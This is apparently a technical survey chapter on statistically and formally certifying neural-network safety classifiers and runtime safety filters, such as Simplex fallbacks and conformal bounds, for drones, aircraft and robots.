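An engineer who only needs to know whether a classifier meets a target can stop testing once the evidence is clear. Phan and colleagues used the *sequential probability ratio test* of the statistician Abraham Wald for this. Their target was a false-negative share of at most 0.2%. No practical sample can distinguish 0.2% from a value just above it, so the test compares 0.1% with 0.3%. After m states with k misses, it computes how much more likely the results are under 0.3% than under 0.1%:

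R = (0.003/0.001)ᵏ × (0.997/0.999)^(m−k).

Each miss triples R, and each state that isn't a miss lowers R by about 0.2%. With both error bounds at 0.01, the classifier passes when R falls to 1/99 and fails when R reaches 99.

A classifier with no misses passes when R reaches 1/99, after 2,293 states. The published counts are all multiples of 100, and eight of the 15 classifiers that passed did so at 2,300. Each miss adds about 549 to the number of states needed to pass. The counts of 2,900, 3,400 and 4,000 therefore correspond to one, two and three misses, and the decision tree that needed 15,000 states on the pendulum must have missed 23. A classifier can fail much sooner, since five misses among the first 453 states are enough.

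A pass is weaker evidence than "at most 0.2%" suggests. A classifier has only about a 1% chance of passing if misses truly make up 0.3% or more of all states, but the test guarantees no particular error rate for shares between 0.1% and 0.3%. Because the test data were balanced, with half the states unsafe, the miss rate among unsafe states is twice the share among all states. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the miss rate is below 0.6%, but not that it is at most 0.4%. A fixed test of 1,533 states that allowed no misses could rule out a 0.3% share at 99% confidence, but a single miss would fail the classifier.

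Phan and colleagues ran this test and a similar one for 99.7% accuracy on four systems. They left out the helicopter and the powertrain, whose classifiers were clearly outside these limits with 20,000 training states. Only the deep network with S-shaped units passed all eight tests. The method is slow when the true rate is close to the target. In their 2017 preprint, two of 126 tests were still undecided after 50,000 states.

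### A guarantee from thirty unsafe examples

A fast simulator can easily produce thousands of positive states, but collecting that many from real traffic is hard. Luo and colleagues wanted a guarantee that works with a few dozen, so they used *conformal prediction*, which sets a threshold by comparing a new case with held-out ones.

Suppose an engineer has 30 unsafe states that the classifier was not trained on. The classifier gives each one a score for how safe it looks, such as 1 − N(s). The system then raises an alarm for a new state unless its score is higher than all 30 scores. If the new state is unsafe and comes from the same source as the 30, each of the 31 states is equally likely to have the highest score. The system misses the new state only if it has the highest score, so the miss probability is 1/31, or about 3.2%.

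The argument holds even if the network is inaccurate. It requires only that the 31 states be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could appear is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. With more examples, the rule can be less strict. Given 99 unsafe examples, the system can stay silent when at most four of them look safer than the new state, and the miss probability is 5%.

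The rule uses only unsafe examples, so the guarantee still holds if unsafe states become more or less common, unlike a false-negative share measured in a test. However, the 3.2% is an average over all unsafe states from that source, and the miss rate could be much higher in rain or at high speed.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on 952 recorded driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, using an off-the-shelf program that predicts where other vehicles will go. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples, misses stayed within the bound and false alarms were well below 1%. On a robot-grasping data set, a 5% target gave 5% misses and 11% false alarms, and a 10% target gave 10% misses and 4% false alarms. When they replaced the grasping score with random numbers, the bound on misses still held, but the system raised an alarm in 90% to 95% of the safe cases. A valid guarantee therefore doesn't show that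 the classifier is good, and an engineer has to check the false alarms as well.

### The same threshold with a stronger guarantee

With 30 examples, the rule sets the threshold at the lowest network output among them. Tong, Feng and Li's strictest method uses the same threshold, but it limits the chance that one particular set of 30 examples gives a threshold with too high a miss rate. The conformal figure of 1/31 is instead an average over all the sets of 30 that an engineer might have drawn.

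If 1,000 engineers each sampled their own 30 unsafe states, their classifiers would have an average miss rate of 3.2%, but about 215 would exceed 5%, including about 42 that would exceed 10%. No engineer could tell from their 30 examples whether their own classifier was one of these.

| Unsafe examples | Average miss rate | Miss rate that the classifier stays below with 95% confidence | Chance that its miss rate exceeds 5% |
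|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.2% | 9.5% | 21% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 300 | 0.33% | 1.0% | Below one in a million |

Luo and colleagues argue that the high-confidence kind of guarantee needs far more data. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. To show with confidence 1 − δ that the miss rate is at most α, it requires at least

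n = ln(1/δ)/(2α²)

unsafe examples. For α = δ = 5%, that is about 600, even if the classifier misses none of them. They describe the underlying bound as the tightest possible up to constants, but this is not true for rates near zero. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the large random variation of a rate near 50%, while a low miss rate varies much less. The exact binomial calculation behind Tong, Feng and Li's method needs only 59. With 600 examples, the exact method would still confirm a miss rate below 5% if the classifier had missed 20 of them.

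The high-confidence guarantee therefore needs about 3/α examples, and the conformal one needs about 1/α. Using three times as many examples is usually worthwhile when a simulator supplies them.

The more important guarantee depends on who relies on it. Luo and colleagues point out that most drivers will face at most one collision, so a guarantee that holds on average may be enough for them, while a company with a large fleet has more reason to worry about many failures at once. If the company installs the same threshold in every car, and that threshold was set using an unlucky sample of 30 examples, the whole fleet is affected.

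Luo and colleagues reply that the miss rate varied very little when they repeated the experiment on random splits of a second driving data set. They report a variance of 0.0014 with a target of 6%, but that is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half the target. Some of this spread presumably comes from the small number of unsafe cases in each test split. The figures are about what the theory predicts for so few examples, and they give a fleet owner little reassurance.

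### Too few examples mean many false alarms

With thirty examples, a system cannot guarantee a miss probability much below 1/31 without raising many false alarms. The strictest rule that doesn't always raise an alarm misses 3.2% of unsafe states. To reach a target of 1%, the system can follow that rule in a randomly chosen 31% of cases and raise an alarm in the rest, whatever the score. It then raises a false alarm on at least 69% of safe states.

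Luo and colleagues prove the general limit: with T unsafe examples and a miss probability of at most ε,

false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − (1 + T)ε.

| Unsafe examples | Lowest possible false-alarm rate for 1% misses | For 0.1% misses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 69% | 96.9% |
| 99 | 0% | 90% |
| 999 | 0% | 0% |

A zero in the table means only that this limit no longer applies. The real false-alarm rate also depends on how well the score separates safe states from unsafe ones. The proof covers rules that use only the order of the scores and make no assumption about their distribution. Luo and colleagues conjecture that the limit holds for other rules too.

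### Rejecting uncertain predictions

The methods described so far either raise an alarm or do not. *Neural Predictive Monitoring*, which Cairoli and colleagues review, adds the option of rejecting the network's answer as unreliable. The system could then pass the state to a slower checker or treat it as unsafe.

For each possible label, the method asks how unusual the new state would be if that label were correct. It first computes a *nonconformity score*, which is 1 minus the likelihood the network gives to the label. It then compares the score with the scores of held-out states. The proportion that look at least as unusual, counting the new state itself, is the label's *p-value*. (The full formula breaks ties at random.)

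Suppose there are 999 held-out positive states and 999 negative ones, and the network's output for a new state is 0.03.

- Only 4 of the positive states have an output that low. The p-value for "positive" is (4 + 1)/1,000 = 0.005.
- Of the negative states, 79 have an output that high. The p-value for "negative" is (79 + 1)/1,000 = 0.08.

The engineer chooses an error level ε, and the method keeps every label whose p-value exceeds it. At ε = 0.01 only "negative" remains, so the prediction is clear. At ε = 0.001 both labels remain, so the prediction is ambiguous. At ε = 0.1 neither remains, which means the state resembles neither class of held-out examples. Cairoli and colleagues summarise the p-values as *confidence*, which is 1 minus the second-largest p-value (here 99.5%), and *credibility*, which is the largest p-value (here 0.08). A low value of either is a reason to reject the prediction.

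The example uses separate held-out sets for the two classes, which guarantees that the true label remains for at least 1 − ε of the states in each class. The ordinary version pools the held-out states and guarantees this only for all states taken together. If one state in a hundred is positive and ε is 1%, the ordinary version could discard the correct label for every positive state and still meet its guarantee. With separate sets, a system that raises an alarm unless "negative" is the only label left has a miss probability of at most ε, because a miss requires the method to have discarded "positive" for a positive state. The monitor is then at least as cautious as Luo and colleagues' rule, which also compares unsafe states only with other unsafe states.

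A second classifier makes the final decision to reject a state. It learns from further labelled states which combinations of confidence and credibility tend to go with errors. The conformal guarantee covers the sets of labels, but not this learned rule or the states that remain after rejection, so an engineer who wants a miss rate for those has to measure it on new states.

Rejection can also miss false negatives, because with this nonconformity score, confidence and credibility depend only on the network's output. For two classes, the method can therefore only mark certain ranges of outputs as doubtful. It can flag a positive state with an output of 0.3, but it cannot distinguish one with an output of 0.0001 from a safe state.

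### Error rates by region

Counting errors separately in different parts of the state space can reveal confident misses. In the 2017 preprint, Phan and colleagues divided the pendulum's two-variable state space into a 20-by-20 grid and did the same for the neuron. They tested 10,000 uniformly drawn states in each of the 400 cells, or four million states per model.

Most cells had no errors, and those with errors lay along the boundary. For the pendulum, the 99% intervals for the false-negative share stayed below 1.9% in every cell, which implies at most about 150 misses in the worst cell. The same network had missed one state in 10,000 over the whole space, so the share in one cell could be up to about 150 times the overall share. For the neuron, the intervals reached 3.76%. These are again shares of all the states in a cell, so the miss rate could be much higher in a cell with few positive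 states.

Each result is an average over states drawn uniformly from one cell, so a small region with many misses can go unnoticed. Each of the 400 intervals also has a 1% chance of excluding the true value, so a few of them are likely to be wrong. To be 99% sure of all the cells at once, the engineer has to raise the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for a cell without observed misses from 0.053% to about 0.11%.

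The full grid becomes impractical as variables are added. The quadcopter's grid would have 20⁷ cells, or 1.28 billion. An engineer could instead divide the states by altitude and vertical speed alone and draw the other five variables at random within each cell. Phan and colleagues suggest training the network further or changing its threshold in the problem regions, or replacing it there with a certified reachability checker.

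### Checking every state in a box

Network verification can establish what the classifier does at every state in a region, including states nobody has sampled. For example, the one-variable network with a steepness of 1,000 and a threshold of 0.5 has a learned boundary of 0.302, while the true boundary is 0.300. Between 0.303 and 0.310, the network's output is never below 0.73, so it calls every state in that interval positive. Between 0.300 and 0.310, the output can fall to 0.12, so the interval may contain misses. This network's lowest output is always at the left end of the interval. For a real network, a verification program computes a guaranteed lower bound on the output across a box of states.

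An engineer cannot tell from a bound on the output which states are truly unsafe. To prove that a box contains no misses, the engineer also needs a reachability tool to show that the whole box is unsafe, or at least to identify the part that is. If both proofs succeed, the result holds for every state in the box, without assuming a distribution over states.

Cairoli and colleagues describe a drone monitor by Yel and others that uses verification to find input regions where the network might produce false negatives, and they consider it complementary to their own rejection method. The monitor can find a confident miss that rejection would let through, but its verification algorithms support only deterministic networks with sigmoid units. The exact verifier of Clement and colleagues and the dReal checks in CARe also prove properties over a whole region, but both have worked only on small systems.

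### Sampled bounds for value functions

Engineers may have no correct labels for a value function in nine or thirteen variables, and therefore no way to count misses. They can still sample states and check some other property of them.

Lin and Bansal (2024), whose method Givens and colleagues adapted, apply a conformal bound to simulated runs. A run that enters the unsafe set is direct evidence of failure, at least for the learned controller and disturbance used in that simulation. The bound applies to starting states drawn the same way as the sample.

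Givens and colleagues instead check how well the network satisfies the conditions that keep its value at or below the true one. They draw 200,000 random pairs of a state and a remaining time, record the *violation* at each pair (the amount by which r or V − g exceeds zero), and sort the violations from smallest to largest. The 99th percentile of the sample is in place 198,000, but they use the violation in place 198,137 and call it δ. The extra 137 places give them 99.9% confidence that at least 99% of the sampling distribution has a violation of at most δ.

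They then label a state unsafe if V ≤ δT, where T = 1 is the time horizon. The table shows how much of the state space the enlarged unsafe sets fill.

| Problem | Truly unsafe | DeepReach, enlarged | ConDR, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D | 8.6% | 11.6% | 9.7% |
| Air6D | 7.4% | 12.9% | 9.4% |
| Three vehicles, 9 variables | Unknown | 37.9% | 24.7% |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables | Unknown | 12.4% | 7.1% |

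If the enlarged sets contain every unsafe state, the false-alarm rate on Air6D is about 2.2% for ConDR and 6.0% for DeepReach, up from 0.65% and 0.32% before the shift. Part of ConDR's advantage is that DeepReach has to shift by 2δ, because its formula, unlike ConDR's, does not guarantee that V stays at or below g.

The sampled δ does not bound the miss rate. Sampling bounds the violation for only 99% of the distribution, but the proof of containment requires the bound to hold everywhere, so Givens and colleagues do not call the result a formal certificate. The other 1% could matter a great deal, because 1% of the state space by volume equals about 14% of Air6D's unsafe region. A region where the violation exceeds the bound can also cause misses elsewhere, because a state's value depends on the trajectories that start there, and some of them may pass through that region.

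### Certifying a region and then extending it

*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) certifies regions in which a drone can trust a learned controller. The paper counts a state as safe if some control can bring the system to a target within the time horizon without breaking a constraint on the way.

The method first measures how far neighbouring trajectories drift apart. It draws many pairs of nearby starting states, applies the same controls to both and records the largest separation at each time step. Suppose a simulated run stays at least 0.5 metres from every obstacle. If neighbouring runs drift from it by at most 0.3 metres, they stay at least 0.2 metres from every obstacle, and the method can certify the neighbourhood, provided that they also reach the target. If they can drift by 0.6 metres, they might hit an obstacle, so the method cannot certify the neighbourhood.

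The number of pairs comes from *scenario optimization*, a theory of how well a solution that satisfies all sampled cases will do on new ones:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

Here ε is the allowed probability of a violation, β is the chance that the guarantee is wrong, and d is the number of quantities estimated from the sample. For ε = 1%, β = 0.1% and d = 1, the formula requires 1,582 pairs.

From this, Smith and colleagues conclude that, with confidence 1 − β, the probability that a state is both unsafe and certified safe is at most ε. This probability is the share of false negatives among all states drawn from their sampling distribution. If 10% of the sampled states are unsafe, an ε of 1% allows a miss rate of up to 10%. If the certificate covers 20% of the states, the same ε allows up to 5% of the certified states to be unsafe.

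The printed proof also appears to have a gap. It bounds the drift at each time step separately, but a certificate is valid only if the bounds hold at all steps together. For a horizon of 50 steps, treating the drift bounds as one problem with d = 50 can repair this, but it raises the requirement to about 11,400 pairs.

The global certificate leaves out many safe states, so the method tries to extend it during flight. It finds the point on the edge of the certified region nearest to the drone and samples states from a ball around that point. If a simulated run from any of these states fails, the method shrinks the ball to exclude that state and samples again. Once every run in a sample succeeds, the drone can use the learned controller inside the ball. With enough samples, at most a fraction ε of the states in the ball lead to failure, again with confidence 1 − β. This guarantee applies only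 to states drawn uniformly from the ball, and the drone's actual state is not a random draw.

Smith and colleagues apply the guarantee only to the last sample and leave extending it to the whole search for future work. Each extra round increases the risk that an unsuitable ball will pass by luck. Over ten rounds, the chance of this happening at least once is at most 10β. Testing each round at β/10 would restore the intended confidence but require about 460 more simulated runs per round when ε is 1%.

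## Using the classifier in a running system

A miss rate describes single states, but a running machine queries its classifier many times a second and uses each output to select a controller. Whether a wrong output causes an accident depends on when it occurs, how long the error lasts and what the fallback controller does.

### The control loop

The usual arrangement is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* in 2001. According to Crenshaw (2008), it combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The main controller is the learner: it performs well, but nobody has verified it. The fallback is the instructor.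 A decision module chooses between them, and here the classifier does that job:

1. Read the sensors and estimate the state.
2. Run the classifier on the state.
3. If the output is below the threshold, send the main controller's command to the motors.
4. Otherwise, send the fallback's command, and keep the fallback in charge until the state is well inside the safe region.

The fallback can be very simple. Auto GCAS, a system that stops fighter jets from flying into the ground, uses a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains. The waiting rule in step 4 prevents *chattering*, which is rapid switching back and forth when the state is near the boundary. Chattering wears out motors and makes motion jerky.

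Using a neural classifier as the decision module in a Simplex system weakens the safety argument. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that a Simplex system is guaranteed to stay safe only if both the fallback controller and the decision module work correctly. The design protects against faults in the main controller, but not against a decision module that misses unsafe states. If that module is a neural network, the engineer can at best guarantee a low probability of failing to switch to the fallback.

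Other designs don't use a neural network. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check safety while the system runs, so nobody has to verify the fallback in advance. But Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that a small onboard computer may not finish safety proofs in time. They instead certify many small regions from which the fallback can recover before the system runs, then combine the relevant ones during operation. On a wheeled robot, their decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst.

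### How far ahead to look

Suppose the main controller would bring the machine into the unsafe set at time t_c. With a time bound T, the state becomes positive at t_c − T. The fallback takes effect after a delay D, which includes the wait for the next query, the computing time and the motors' response. If the fallback has to start at least R before t_c to prevent the accident, it is in time when

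t_c − T + D ≤ t_c − R, which is the same as T ≥ D + R.

The time bound must therefore cover the detection delay plus the recovery time, with some room to spare for errors.

For example, a drone sinking at 6 metres per second, with a fallback that can slow the descent by 3 metres per second every second, needs 6²/(2 × 3) = 6 metres to stop. The fallback therefore has to start at least 1 second before the drone would otherwise hit the ground. If D is 0.15 seconds, T must be at least 1.15 seconds. With T = 1, even a perfect classifier would raise the alarm only at 6 metres, the fallback would take effect at 5.1 metres, and the drone would hit the ground at 2.3 metres per second.

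The calculation should use the longest delay, not the average. Jäger and colleagues' longest delay was almost 150 times their average. Extra checks add to the delay. In *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, a prediction took about a microsecond, but calculating its confidence and credibility took 0.3 to 2 milliseconds.

With a very long time bound, more states in a nondeterministic system count as positive because of unlikely futures, so the fallback takes over more often when nothing would have gone wrong.

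The network can also predict whether the *fallback* could still keep the machine safe from the current state, as Sun and colleagues' humanoid monitor does. The system then has to switch before the state leaves the region from which the fallback can recover. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which shrinks that region by the furthest the state can move in one time step. For a drone that can sink at up to 10 metres per second and checks its state ten times a second, the region shrinks by 1 metre.

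### Where a miss does harm

If the classifier misses a band of positive states of width d along the boundary, the alarm comes d/v late for a machine that crosses the band at speed v. With T = 2, the sinking drone's states become positive at 12 metres. If the classifier misses those between 12 and 10.8 metres, the alarm comes 0.2 seconds late, which does no harm because T − D − R leaves 0.85 seconds to spare. If the missed band reached down to 5 metres, the alarm would come too late to prevent a crash.

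Here v is the speed at which the state moves away from the boundary, which can be much lower than its overall speed. The pendulum is an extreme case. An undisturbed pendulum never moves from a negative state to a positive one, because its starting state determines whether it will pass the 45-degree limit. A push can make its state positive, but the state then moves almost parallel to the boundary.

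Suppose the learned boundary is 0.001 too high in speed at every angle, and a push leaves the pendulum at an angle of 0.5 with a speed of 1.0450, about 0.0005 past the true boundary. By the formula for the peak, the pendulum stays in the missed strip for 0.47 time units, so the alarm comes 0.19 time units before the limit instead of 0.66. The error matters little here because the pendulum passes the limit by only a hundredth of a degree, but even this thin strip removes most of the warning time.

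A region of false negatives deep among the positive states can prevent an alarm. A drone that drifts into the region first passes through states that the classifier labels correctly, so the fallback has already taken over. But a gust or a sudden change of mode can put the drone straight into the region without triggering an alarm. The region can also cancel an alarm if the loop returns control to the main controller at the first negative label, which is another reason for the waiting rule.

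### From errors per state to errors per hour

At ten queries a second, a classifier labels 36,000 states an hour. If nearly all of them are negative, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 36 false alarms an hour. One false alarm per 100 hours would require a rate of about 0.00003%.

These figures count individual labels, and wrong labels tend to occur consecutively because states a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. A fixed network also gives the same output whenever the same state recurs. The 36 false alarms might be 36 separate interruptions or three lasting 1.2 seconds each.

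Misses are more dangerous when they come in a row. If the miss rate is 1% and errors are independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is one in 10²⁰. But if a drone spends its last second in a region where the classifier misses the danger, all ten queries in that second are misses. With the same 1% miss rate, this could happen in as many as one in a hundred dangerous approaches. The miss rate alone isn't enough to determine where the true figure lies between these extremes. Runs of errors also weaken the rule of requiring two alarms in a row before switching. The rule filters out isolated false alarms but not long runs of them, and it delays the response to every real alarm by one query.

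The better test is to simulate whole approaches to the unsafe set and count those in which the alarm comes too late. The earlier sample sizes still apply, with approaches in place of states. If the alarm comes in time in all 2,995 independent simulated approaches, the engineer can be 95% confident that it comes too late in fewer than 0.1% of such approaches.

### Collision rates with learned value functions

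Givens and colleagues ran this kind of test on ConDR, their method for training a conservative value function. A simple main controller flew the aircraft straight ahead. Whenever the learned value V was zero or below, the filter replaced the controller's command with the control that raises V fastest. In the two pursuit problems, an opponent either flew directly at the aircraft or used the worst-case manoeuvres from a separate DeepReach model.

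Givens and colleagues tested each trained network from 400 starting states. For the pursuit problems, they could choose states that an exact solution showed to be safe. The other two problems have no exact solution, so failure may have been unavoidable from some of their starting states.

| Problem | Starts | No filter | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D, direct pursuit | Verified safe | 17.8% | 4.6% | 9.0% | 0% |
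| Air3D, learned opponent | Verified safe | 21.5% | 4.0% | 17.2% | 0.4% |
| Air6D, direct pursuit | Verified safe | 14.0% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Air6D, learned opponent | Verified safe | 16.0% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Three vehicles, 9 variables | Unverified | 15.5% | 12.6% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables | Unverified | 8.5% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 5.2% |

ConDR had the fewest collisions in every row, usually without intervening noticeably more often. The quadrotor was the exception: ConDR intervened on 1.4% of time steps and DeepReach on 0.6%. Raising DeepReach's or MADR's threshold also eliminated collisions on Air3D under direct pursuit, but those filters then intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR. (Zero collisions in 400 runs still allow a true rate of up to about 0.75% for any one network.)

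The miss rate predicted collisions poorly. On Air3D, there were no collisions under direct pursuit, even with the one ConDR network that missed some unsafe states. On Air6D, ConDR reduced DeepReach's miss rate by a factor of 20 but reduced collisions with the learned opponent by only a fifth.

Air6D is the same game as Air3D in different coordinates, so it is no harder to survive. The most likely explanation is the override control, which the filter computes from the gradient of V. The gradient can be wrong even where the sign of V is right.

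### A filter with no misses and more collisions

A trial network by Givens and colleagues labelled every state unsafe, so it missed no unsafe states. With this network as its filter, the aircraft collided in 34.8% of Air3D runs, about twice as often as with no filter.

The boat near the rocks shows how this can happen. Suppose that, at x metres from the rocks, the network has learned

V = x − τ(10 + 2x).

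With one second left, V = −10 − x, which is negative everywhere, so the filter overrides the main controller at every position. But V now increases as x decreases, so the control that raises V fastest is full speed towards the rocks.

The trial network's only loss penalised r = ∂V/∂τ − H when it was above zero. For this V, r is −9 or lower at every position, so the loss is zero. Because training did not require V to match the true value, the slopes of V did not reliably indicate where the safe states were.

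A classifier with a separate fallback does not have this problem, but permanent alarms would still keep the fallback in control, even in situations it was not designed for.

### Retreat, hold or correct slightly

The choice of fallback can matter more than the rule that triggers it. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot arm that carries objects past a charged battery. A metal object can short-circuit the battery if it comes close to both terminals at once. A trained policy, OpenVLA, turned camera images and an instruction into movements, and a geometric rule rather than a neural classifier blocked dangerous ones. Cao and colleagues changed the fallback but kept the rule and its margin the same. Each row covers 192 runs, and a run counts as hazardous if the object came within 20 millimetres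 of both terminals.

| Fallback | Task completed | Hazardous runs | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat from the hazard | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Smallest correction that satisfies the rule | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| First acceptable move from a list, closest to the command first | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

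Holding still reduced the number of completed tasks by two-thirds and was no safer than retreating. The intervention rate suggests that this happens because the arm stays in place, so the policy keeps outputting similar moves and the filter keeps blocking them. The two smaller corrections preserve more of the intended motion but keep the object near the edge of the forbidden region, where the danger is greatest.

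Retreating also worked best with a second policy and a different task, where holding still did not change the hazard rate. But the system needs somewhere safe to retreat to, so a drone between two walls may do better to hover.

### When the model is wrong

A classifier trained in simulation inherits the simulator's errors. Givens and colleagues tested this by making the pursuer faster by a fraction M and the evader slower by the same fraction, while the filter still used the original speeds. They trained ConDR with safety margins ε of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. In each case, the collision rate held roughly steady until M reached about ε and then rose. The network with ε = 0 got worse almost as quickly as DeepReach. A larger margin also makes the learned unsafe region less accurate, roughly in proportion to ε.

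The boat example shows why the margin helps. With ε = 0.02, the ideal learned value is x − 1.02τ, which is slightly too cautious if the current runs at up to 2 metres per second but exactly right if it can reach 2.02. Givens and colleagues prove more generally that the unsafe region still contains every truly unsafe state if the model error changes H by at most ε and the network satisfies r ≤ −ε everywhere. A trained network meets the second condition only approximately.

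An engineer can get similar protection for a classifier trained on labelled states by simulating the system from each state with several plausible models and labelling the state positive if any simulation reaches the unsafe set.

### Noisy and incomplete measurements

The classifiers described so far receive the full state, but real sensors measure only part of it, with noise, so one reading is sometimes not enough to tell whether the state is safe. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* includes a pendulum for which the monitor receives only a noisy energy reading. The reading depends on the speed and the cosine of the angle, so for the same speed it is the same at angles of 0.5 and −0.5. At a speed of 1.05, the pendulum at 0.5 is swinging outward and will pass the 45-degree limit, while the pendulum at −0.5 is swinging inward and will not.

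The monitor uses a sequence of past readings. The paper compares a network that predicts safety directly from the readings with a two-step design that first reconstructs the states. For the pendulum, with a limit of 30 degrees, the direct network was 96.3% accurate and rejected 27% of its predictions as unreliable, while the two-step design was 98.4% accurate and rejected 10%.

Those tests used independently drawn sequences. On overlapping sequences from long runs, which are closer to what a monitor receives in operation, accuracy fell to 94.2% for the direct network and 91.5% for the two-step one. Both rejected about 31% of their predictions. At ten queries a second, that is about 11,000 rejections an hour, so a system that switched to its fallback after each one would hardly use its main controller.

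Conformal prediction also requires the readings to be exchangeable, and successive readings are not. The effect was small in these tests, where label sets designed to contain the true label 95% of the time did so in 93.4% to 95.9% of cases across the six systems.

Errors that affect several measurements at once are especially harmful. Cao and colleagues gave their filter distances with an error that stayed fixed throughout each run. Independent errors in the positions of the two terminals, with a standard deviation of 20 millimetres, raised the share of hazardous runs from 1.6% to 9.4%. An error in the size of the carried object, with a standard deviation of only 10 millimetres, raised it to 12.0%. If the filter underestimates the object's size, every distance looks too large.

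When it is unclear how the surroundings will behave, a monitor can assume the worst plausible case. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn a range for each probability, such as a 10% to 30% chance that a vehicle moves onto a runway. The monitor then reports the highest risk that any combination of values in those ranges allows. If the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges, it never reports less risk than an ideal monitor with the same sensors would.

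### Filters that work from camera images

Some robots use camera images instead of a list of state variables. A neural network called an encoder compresses each image into a *latent*, a list of perhaps 20 to 200 numbers, and a *latent safety filter* uses those numbers to assess whether actions are safe. If the encoder discards information about an obstacle, no later part of the filter can recover it.

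*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated ball in a maze. Sensors supplied the ball's position and speed, but a randomly placed block appeared only in the images. The paper compared three encoders, each with a conformal threshold meant to accept at most 2% of hazardous actions.

| Encoder | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
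|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to predict the next latent | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| The same, with safety labels added to its training | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder, trained on safety labels only | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

On average, all three filters were at or near the 2% target, but the first accepted more than one in seven of the hazards that the block caused. Its average was still good because it could avoid the walls using the ball's position. On 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, it never gave the two scenes different labels. The filter with the separate encoder labelled both scenes correctly in 86% of the pairs.

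With that filter, the ball also reached as many goals as it did with no filter. The filter reduced wall contacts from 37% of episodes to 6% and block contacts from 11% to 1%. The ball hit walls even less often with the other two filters, but mostly because they stopped it before it had gone far.

Mootz and colleagues prove that each step has at most a 2% chance of taking the ball out of the states from which braking works. The proof assumes that the ball starts in such a state, that braking always works from there, and that the hazards encountered in use resemble those used to set the threshold. The last assumption is doubtful because they set the threshold with random actions, and a planner's actions are not random. The 2% limit also applies to each step separately, so if a planner proposes 20 hazardous actions in an episode, the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 40%.

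Some filters let the user change what counts as unsafe while the system is running. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies an image of the situation to avoid, and the filter keeps the robot away from similar ones. Conformal calibration sets the threshold at which a situation is similar enough to count as unsafe. The calibration does not cover the learned value function, which predicts whether the robot can still avoid that situation. Agrawal and colleagues still apply the calibrated threshold to the value function, assuming that the function's errors are small.

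### Signs of trouble

An operator can see many problems coming without waiting for an accident:

- **More rejected predictions.** When the variance of the measurement noise rose from 0.01 to 0.25 in a model of three water tanks, the neural monitor became less accurate and rejected more of its predictions.
- **A change in alarms per hour.** A rise may mean more danger or more false alarms. A fall may be worse, if the machine has moved into states that the classifier misses.
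- **Growing prediction errors.** If the simulator's forecast for the next second no longer matches what the machine does, the labels may be wrong too.
- **Values outside the training range.** The classifier's answers there are untested, as with the quadcopter at low altitude.
- **Misses in the log.** The oracle is too slow to run on board, but it can label a day's recorded states overnight.

The log check is the only one of these that finds confident misses directly. The engineer should include a random sample of states, not just those near alarms, because a confident miss raises no alarm. Skurka and colleagues similarly compare their learned model with new simulation runs before deployment and collect more data where its risk estimates are still too uncertain.

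### When to relabel, repair or retrain

The right response depends on what has changed.

| Change | What to redo |
|---|---|
| A miss has become more costly, or positive states more common | The threshold |
| The machine visits new states, for example at a windier site | Label states from the new conditions and retrain |
| The sensors are noisier, but the machine is the same | Keep the labels and retrain with the new noise |
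| The controller, the machine's weight or its wear has changed | Update the model, relabel all states and retrain |
| The unsafe set has grown, for example because of a new mast | Relabel states that can reach the new part, then repair or retrain |

After any of these changes, the engineer has to measure the miss rate again on fresh states. Relabelling for a new obstacle can be quick if the engineer has kept the simulated trajectories, because the program only has to check whether those trajectories hit the obstacle. Retraining on uncertain states can also make the monitor more useful by lowering its rejection rate. In the tests with partial measurements, one round of retraining reduced the two-step monitor's average rejection rate from 9% to 6%.

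Local repair can save much of the work when the change affects only a small area. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a neural controller and a *barrier certificate*, a function that proves the controller keeps the system out of the unsafe set. When a new obstacle appears, the method draws a box around it and leaves the controller and certificate unchanged outside the box. Inside the box, it first adjusts only the last layer of the certificate's network. If that fails, it also adjusts the controller, and if that fails too, it retrains both for the box alone.

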